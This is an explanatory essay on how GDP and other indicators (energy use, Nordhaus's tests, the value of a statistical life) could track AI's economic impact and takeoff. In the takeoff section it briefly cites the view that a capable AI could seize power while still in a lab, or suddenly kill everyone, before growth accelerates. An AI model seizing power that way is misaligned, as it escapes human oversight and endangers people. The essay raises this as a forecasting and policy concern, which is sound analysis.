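*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) shows that real GDP can also grow at a constant rate when the quantity, quality and variety of goods never grow exponentially. This requires a steady flow of new goods, which can be the same number every year. Each good's price must also fall relative to newer goods as it ages, and very old goods must take up a limited share of spending. Because statisticians chain together growth rates from neighbouring years, each new good adds a percentage to GDP while it is popular, and these percentages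 compound. Horii finds that measured GDP still tends to understate the gain in well-being, because it captures only part of the benefit of having something new to buy.

A long record of 2% growth is compatible with very different changes in the goods themselves, so we can't determine what technology will be able to do by extending the trend.

### Why GDP works better for comparing countries than futures

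Trammell argues that the usual link between real GDP and prosperity is little evidence about whether a future with faster GDP growth would be better than one with slower growth. He accepts that people are usually better off in countries with a high GDP than in countries with a low one, in booms than in recessions, and in this century than in the last.

Suppose inventors could introduce food, then string quartets, then haircuts, then other goods. Food output grows 5% a year, quartets 5/2%, haircuts 5/3%, and so on. If inventors stop after the nth good, GDP growth eventually settles at 5/n% a year, so futures with more goods end up with slower growth even though people in them are better off. Growth settles at 5% with food alone and 0.5% with ten goods.

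Someone living in any one of these futures would see nothing strange. Richer countries could afford more of everything on sale, output would fall in a recession, and people would have more than their ancestors did. The usual comparisons hold technology roughly fixed or follow a single history, so they cannot show what would have happened if people had invented different things.

Output of new goods often grows faster than output of old ones. Semiconductor output, for example, has grown far faster than output of musical performances. Trammell accepts this objection but gives two reasons why a wider range of goods might still slow growth.

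- A fixed number of researchers has to divide its effort among more products, so each one improves more slowly. Some growth models already use this to explain why growth has not sped up even though the number of researchers has risen greatly.
- Producers often learn by making things, and they make new goods in small quantities. A new good may therefore take longer to improve than one that is already past the prototype stage.

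The growth models in the first case usually assume that goods are close substitutes. The extra variety is then mostly wasted, and people would be better off with faster growth of fewer products. The variety is worth the slower growth only if something like the ceiling on utility applies.

Like the range of goods, the way spending is spread across goods can make measured growth differ from gains in well-being. In *Inequality and Measured Growth*, Oberfield (2023) compares two economies that differ only in how progressive their taxes are. Producers get better at making whatever people buy most. In the more equal economy, people buy more of the same things, so costs fall fastest for goods with large spending shares and measured growth is higher. Well-being still improves at the same rate in both, because people move on to other goods as they get richer and the savings on each product matter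 only for a while.

These models show that GDP growth can be a poor guide to which future is better, but they don't show how often. Trammell believes that the correlation between GDP growth and welfare is weak over periods of 20 years or more. Testing this would require assigning probabilities to the different paths technology might take. He does not attempt that and relies on examples instead.

### Is this just the Baumol effect?

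Economists use the Baumol effect to argue that AI may not speed up growth very much. Jones and Tonetti, for example, model production as a set of tasks in which the weakest links limit total output. In their model, growth slows sharply if people stop automating new tasks, even if machines improve very quickly at the tasks they already do. Trammell argues that new goods could create a similar drag even if full automation removed every weak link.

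In the comments on Trammell's post, Jess Riedel objected that neither automation nor invention matters much to the result of the two-good example. He kept the same utility function but made good 2 available from the beginning, with productivity growing at a constant rate for each good. People buy only good 1 until they have enough of it, then start shifting their spending to good 2, so GDP growth gradually falls from good 1's rate to good 2's. If the rates are 5% and 1%, GDP growth falls to about 3% after 70 years. Tripling both rates when people start buying good 2 would still leave long-run growth of only 3%, less than the original 5%.

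Riedel concluded that if people's wants have not produced such a slowdown so far, there is little reason to expect AI to trigger one. He expects advanced AI to bring rapid GDP growth as long as some people have ambitions with no natural limit, such as exploring other galaxies.

Trammell was willing to call the effect "basically Baumol", but disagreed with Riedel about the past. If AI only made the economy move faster along its existing path, he said, Riedel would be right, and a slowdown at the same time would be a coincidence. But a technology powerful enough to automate everything would probably also let people make things they would otherwise never have made. Faster production and the change in what people buy would then have the same cause.

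Riedel asked what such a thing could be. Given enough time, an economy without full automation could presumably make at least a little of almost anything. He could think of only one contrived exception, a human painting of a fully automated economy. Trammell changed his title to mention new goods, and by the end they disagreed mainly about how likely the effect was.

Riedel's version shows that the mechanism doesn't require AI. His question is a bigger problem for Trammell's account of why AI would trigger it, since it is easier to imagine AI making expensive things cheap than making impossible things possible. But whether a product was impossible or just too expensive may not matter much for GDP. A product that would otherwise have stayed too expensive for centuries has no share of spending today, so past data are little help in predicting how fast its output would grow. Riedel also suspected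 that a lasting slowdown would require extreme differences between goods, either in how quickly people tire of them or in how fast productivity grows. The model in which every good becomes free partly answers this, since people value all its goods in the same way and each good follows the same path at a different time.

Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, asked who or what would make the new goods. He thinks machines have tended to replace workers in making existing products, while new products that need a lot of human labour have kept appearing and raised wages. If machines can also make most of the new products, he would not expect productivity in making them to stagnate as it does for good 2. Trammell thought this was a fair prediction, but replied that GDP growth can stay modest even if the output of every good accelerates. The answer to Tadepalli's question still affects how low growth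 could go, because if machines can quickly increase production of whatever people want next, the economy is unlikely to look like the one growing at 1.5%.

Trammell presented the slowdown only as a possibility. New goods could also speed up GDP growth if people shifted their spending to products whose output was growing faster than average. In 2025 he said he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the boost from automating production. By August 2026 he was calling them the bottleneck that stood out to him most, because they can keep appearing for as long as people keep inventing.

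## Choosing a measure to track AI's economic effect and read takeoff forecasts

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it and transforms the economy. Forecasters often define it by economic growth, so their forecasts depend on how statisticians measure output and on whether the economy speeds up before or after AI becomes dangerous.

### Takeoff as a jump in growth

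The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days and a slow one takes decades or centuries, according to a summary by the research group AI Impacts. What has to happen in that time is less clear. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

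Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output now grows about 3% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has seen. He expects takeoff to be slow because developers will build very powerful AI before they build incredibly powerful AI. Very powerful AI might bring growth of 50% a year, and he thinks incredibly powerful AI will probably come years later. He also considers output a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantage.

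Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, defined transformative AI as software that would speed up world growth tenfold if people used it wherever it was profitable. That would raise growth from today's rate to about 30% a year.

Both definitions depend on what counts as world output. One commenter on Christiano's test imagined measuring world output by how many baskets of selected goods the world's income can buy. Suppose a basket costs $100 and AI makes half of its contents ten times cheaper. The basket then costs $55, and the same income buys 82% more. If AI instead makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs about $50 and the same income buys about 100% more, so the further thousandfold drop in price raises measured output by only about 10%.

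In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo raises a different objection, which would apply even if GDP were measured perfectly. He argues that people could lose the ability to prevent an AI catastrophe well before or well after growth accelerates, and that before is more likely. Growth depends on how widely firms use AI, but the danger depends more on the abilities of the most capable systems, one of which could be able to seize power while still in a laboratory. Eliezer Yudkowsky holds an extreme version of this view, in which growth stays at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. If either is right, anyone who waits for a four-year doubling before acting will wait too long.

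### What a smooth GDP curve can tell us about AI

In 2021, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the argument that AI is unlikely to cause a sudden jump because real GDP has grown smoothly through many earlier changes in technology. He argued that goods lose nearly all their weight in GDP once they become very cheap, so GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has not revolutionised. In his view, even after a huge advance in AI, goods that stayed expensive, such as paintings by the old masters, would dominate GDP.

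How much this matters depends on which prices statisticians use. Suppose a good takes up 10% of spending. In one year AI increases its output 100-fold, its price falls 100-fold, and nothing else changes. Real GDP grows 11% if measured at the new prices, but 58% if chained over very short steps. Wentworth knows that the US chains its figures, but he thinks his description is roughly right over long periods.

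The good in this example keeps its 10% share even though its price has collapsed. A good loses weight only if its price falls faster than its quantity rises. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for this in 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take up a slightly smaller share of spending, but this reduced growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology's share rose as its prices fell. So shifting weights probably explain little of the smoothness of the US record, although such broad categories hide a lot of change within them.

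Wentworth suggested that GDP at 1960 prices is a better guide to how strange today's world would look to someone from 1960. Trammell replied that fixed prices can overstate growth. Suppose someone finds a way to make caviar very cheaply and builds a car that runs on it. Every tank of fuel would count as a tank of caviar at today's price, so GDP would soar even though people were only driving as before. Transistors are a real example. Jess Riedel noted that one cost about $1,000 in 1949 and that the world now makes almost a sextillion (10²¹) a year. At the 1949 price, they would be worth nearly 10²⁴ dollars, or several billion times world GDP. Trammell made the same point in 2026, writing that turning the oceans into orange juice would make for a weird world but not an economic explosion.

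### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Besides GDP growth, one can look for other changes that should accompany an AI takeoff. Nordhaus did this in the same paper, whose final version appeared in 2021. He defines an economic singularity as growth above 20% a year.

In his model, the outcome depends on how easily producers can replace labour with information capital, such as computers and software. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour that producers use when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, capital takes a growing share of income as it improves, and growth accelerates. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more productive each year, growth explodes after about 70 years.

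Nordhaus derived six tests from this and applied them to US data up to about 2015. The last column of the table shows how much each depends on measured real output or price indices.

| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Dependence on real output or price indices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Unclear, close to 1 | Partial, through estimates of the quantity of capital |
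| Faster productivity growth | No | Heavy |
| Rising capital share of income | Yes, slowly | None, since it compares money incomes |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | No | Heavy |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes, slowly | Light, to revalue older equipment |
| Fast productivity growth outside information technology | No | Heavy |

The last test is Nordhaus's check for mismeasurement. If computers were improving faster than the statistics showed, industries that use them should appear to produce more from the same inputs. He found no such broad increase, but the test cannot detect gains that official statistics also miss in the final product, such as better medical treatment.

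The two positive results came from the tests that depend least on price indices. Both shares were rising very slowly, so the results are weak evidence that bad price data were hiding a singularity. At the trend Nordhaus estimated, capital's share would not reach 80% of income until around 2100. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year at roughly that share. Some of the rise may reflect housing or measurement problems.

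Trammell and Korinek report that updating the analysis to 2025 does not change Nordhaus's conclusions. The same unpublished work found little evidence in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment that machines were close to driving explosive growth by producing more machines.

Trammell helps run a more recent set of indicators, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. It drops the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. The ratio might rise at first, if capital builds up before automation raises output much, but it should eventually fall as each machine produces more.

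In July 2026, the Lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation overall. Two of the 12 indicators showed strong evidence: capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Four showed mild evidence and six were neutral, including growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain).

Those two signals are weaker than they sound. The Lab compares each indicator with the range expected if it had stayed near its 2010 level, so an indicator can qualify as strong by continuing an old upward trend, as both of these did. The signal from real interest rates did change, from neutral in an earlier version of the Lab's tracker to mild by July, but higher rates can have many causes.

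A lack of warning signs in economic data is not very reassuring either. Trammell and Korinek note that theory predicts little advance warning if AI automates AI research first.

### Trammell's forecast for peak growth

In August 2026 Trammell gave his own forecast of how high real GDP growth will peak if people automate everything. He sees a one-in-four chance that it peaks at less than ten times today's rate, and a one-in-four chance that it peaks at more than a trillion times today's rate. He counts only growth rates that last long enough for the economy to grow tenfold.

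In his central case, a fully automated economy grows six or seven orders of magnitude faster than today's. He bases this on how fast machines could copy themselves. In the growth models behind AI forecasts, such an economy grows at the saving rate times the number of robots each robot can build in a year. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so it is possible for a physical system to reproduce this fast. With a saving rate of 20%, robots that matched them would give growth of 50,000-fold a year, more than a million times today's 3%.

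Trammell thinks robots could probably multiply faster than octopuses. Evolution did not necessarily optimise octopuses for speed, and an octopus egg has to build a whole animal by itself, while a robot economy could divide the work among specialised factories. One objection is that octopuses run out of food and space, and robots could face similar limits. In response, Trammell cites Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, which argues that robots would probably be multiplying at roughly this speed before natural resources stopped them.

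His range is so wide because he doesn't know what people will want when they are far richer. After 25 years of 30% growth, the economy would be about 700 times larger, and people might shift their spending towards new goods that are slow to multiply, as in his models of new goods.

He also sees a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply permanently holds back GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. It could be natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts or services that people want from another human. Some of these bottlenecks would disappear if governments banned the goods. Banning beach rentals, for example, could make measured growth explode while leaving people worse off.

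Together, the two cases give ⅓ + (¼ × ⅔) = ½, so Trammell's median forecast is that growth peaks at about ten times today's rate, which is Cotra's threshold for transformative AI. He thinks full automation will probably happen, but gives only about even odds that GDP growth will ever pass that threshold.

### Measures for physical scale, danger and the pace of change

GDP is most useful for questions about spending. Trammell grants that it might be a reasonable guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if people pay attention to goods roughly in proportion to what they spend on them.

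He suggests tracking energy use to measure the physical scale of the economy. It needs no price index, and new goods don't change its weights. It also shows how much room is left for growth. According to Trammell and Korinek, humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight. If energy use grew 30% a year, closing that gap would take more than 30 years.

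Energy use is a poor guide to what machines accomplish. Nordhaus estimates that the energy needed for a given amount of computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s.

Measuring what AI systems can do is a better way to judge danger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In 2025 Trammell and Korinek cited METR's estimate that this length was doubling about every seven months. METR's tasks are largely about software, and a model that can do long tasks isn't necessarily dangerous. Still, this evidence is available before firms adopt a model widely, while GDP changes only afterwards. (An index of AI output such as Korinek and McKelvey's mixes the two, since it rises both when models improve and when people use them more.)

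### Inferring living standards from the value of a statistical life

Trammell and Jones propose a measure of living standards based on the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is the amount people are willing to pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If people would pay $137 to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000, the VSL is $13.7 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation used for 2024.

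Let W be the utility a person expects from the rest of their life, with death counting as zero, and let m be the utility of one more dollar of spending. Cutting the risk of death by a small amount d is worth W × d. Paying x dollars for it costs x × m. The most the person would pay makes these equal, so

VSL = x/d = W/m, which means W = VSL × m

Growth in lifetime utility is therefore growth in the VSL plus growth in m. Nobody can observe m, but saving decisions reveal how fast it changes. Someone who saves a dollar gives up m today and gets back 1 + i dollars next year, where i is the interest rate. They also discount next year's utility at a rate ρ because they are impatient. If they are saving the right amount, m must grow at about ρ − i a year. This gives

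growth in lifetime utility = VSL growth + ρ − i

The formula needs no price index, because higher inflation raises VSL growth and the interest rate by the same amount and the two effects cancel. The formula also covers new and free goods without anyone having to value them separately, since people will pay more to stay alive if such goods make life better.

In the US between 1940 and 2024, the VSL grew 6.0% a year in current dollars. Trammell and Jones assume a discount rate of 1% and an interest rate of 4.7%, the rate on Treasury bills (short-term government debt) plus one percentage point. They add the point because investors accept a lower return on these bills, which are convenient to hold. On these assumptions, lifetime utility grew 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3% a year, or almost sevenfold over the period. By the usual method, which puts real consumption into a fixed utility function, it only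 about doubled.

However, the same slides, from March 2026, show lifetime utility falling 0.5% a year after 1980, or about 20% by 2024. A change of data may explain part of the fall. The VSL estimates up to 1980 come from Costa and Kahn's study of young men's wages in jobs with different risks of death, while the 2024 figure is the government's value for everyone. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell warned that combining such sources might not reveal much, because different methods give very different values. The almost sevenfold gain since 1940 has the same weakness, and would be about fivefold if the VSL had instead risen in proportion to income.

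The interest rate matters even more, because each additional percentage point divides the final result by about 2.3 over 84 years. Trammell and Jones acknowledge that if the right rate is four points above the Treasury bill rate instead of one, the fivefold gain becomes a loss of more than half. The right rate is hard to know because households borrow at high rates, hold risky investments and keep money in accounts that pay almost nothing.

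The VSL can also rise without lives getting better, for example if people stop believing in Heaven or start to overestimate how dangerous their jobs are. And if new products doubled the value of life but tripled the value of an extra dollar, the VSL would fall by a third even though people were better off. The full formula can account for this, but only if interest rates reflect the change. For now, the method is more convincing as a way to avoid the new goods problem than as an estimate of how much better off people are.

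### Policies triggered by economic indicators

AI could transform the economy faster than legislatures can respond. In 2025 Trammell suggested that governments agree in advance on policies that take effect once an indicator crosses a threshold. For example, people who disagree about whether AI will push down wages might still support a universal basic income that starts to grow if capital's share of income passes 80%.

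That indicator suits the purpose because it measures who receives income and does not depend on a price index, but the threshold may be too high. If labour's share fell from 60% to 20%, total wages would fall unless output at least tripled. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital's share reaches 80% only when the economy is already growing about 20% a year. A lower threshold, or one based on wages themselves, would protect workers sooner.

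GDP would be a poor trigger for safety rules. Kokotajlo's argument implies that the trigger could go off too late, and new goods could keep it from going off at all. A change in statistical methods could also set it off by accident. If BEA adopted an AI price index like Korinek and McKelvey's, measured growth could jump even if nothing else changed. Any law with a GDP trigger would have to specify which index to use and, because BEA revises its figures, which data release. The VSL is even less suitable, as Costa and Kahn produced only five estimates covering 40 years.

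Safety rules could instead depend on what AI models can do. President Biden's executive order on AI and California's bill SB 1047 both tied requirements to features of the models, though neither is in force. Regulators can test a model before its release, but they have to decide in advance which abilities matter and update the tests as models improve.
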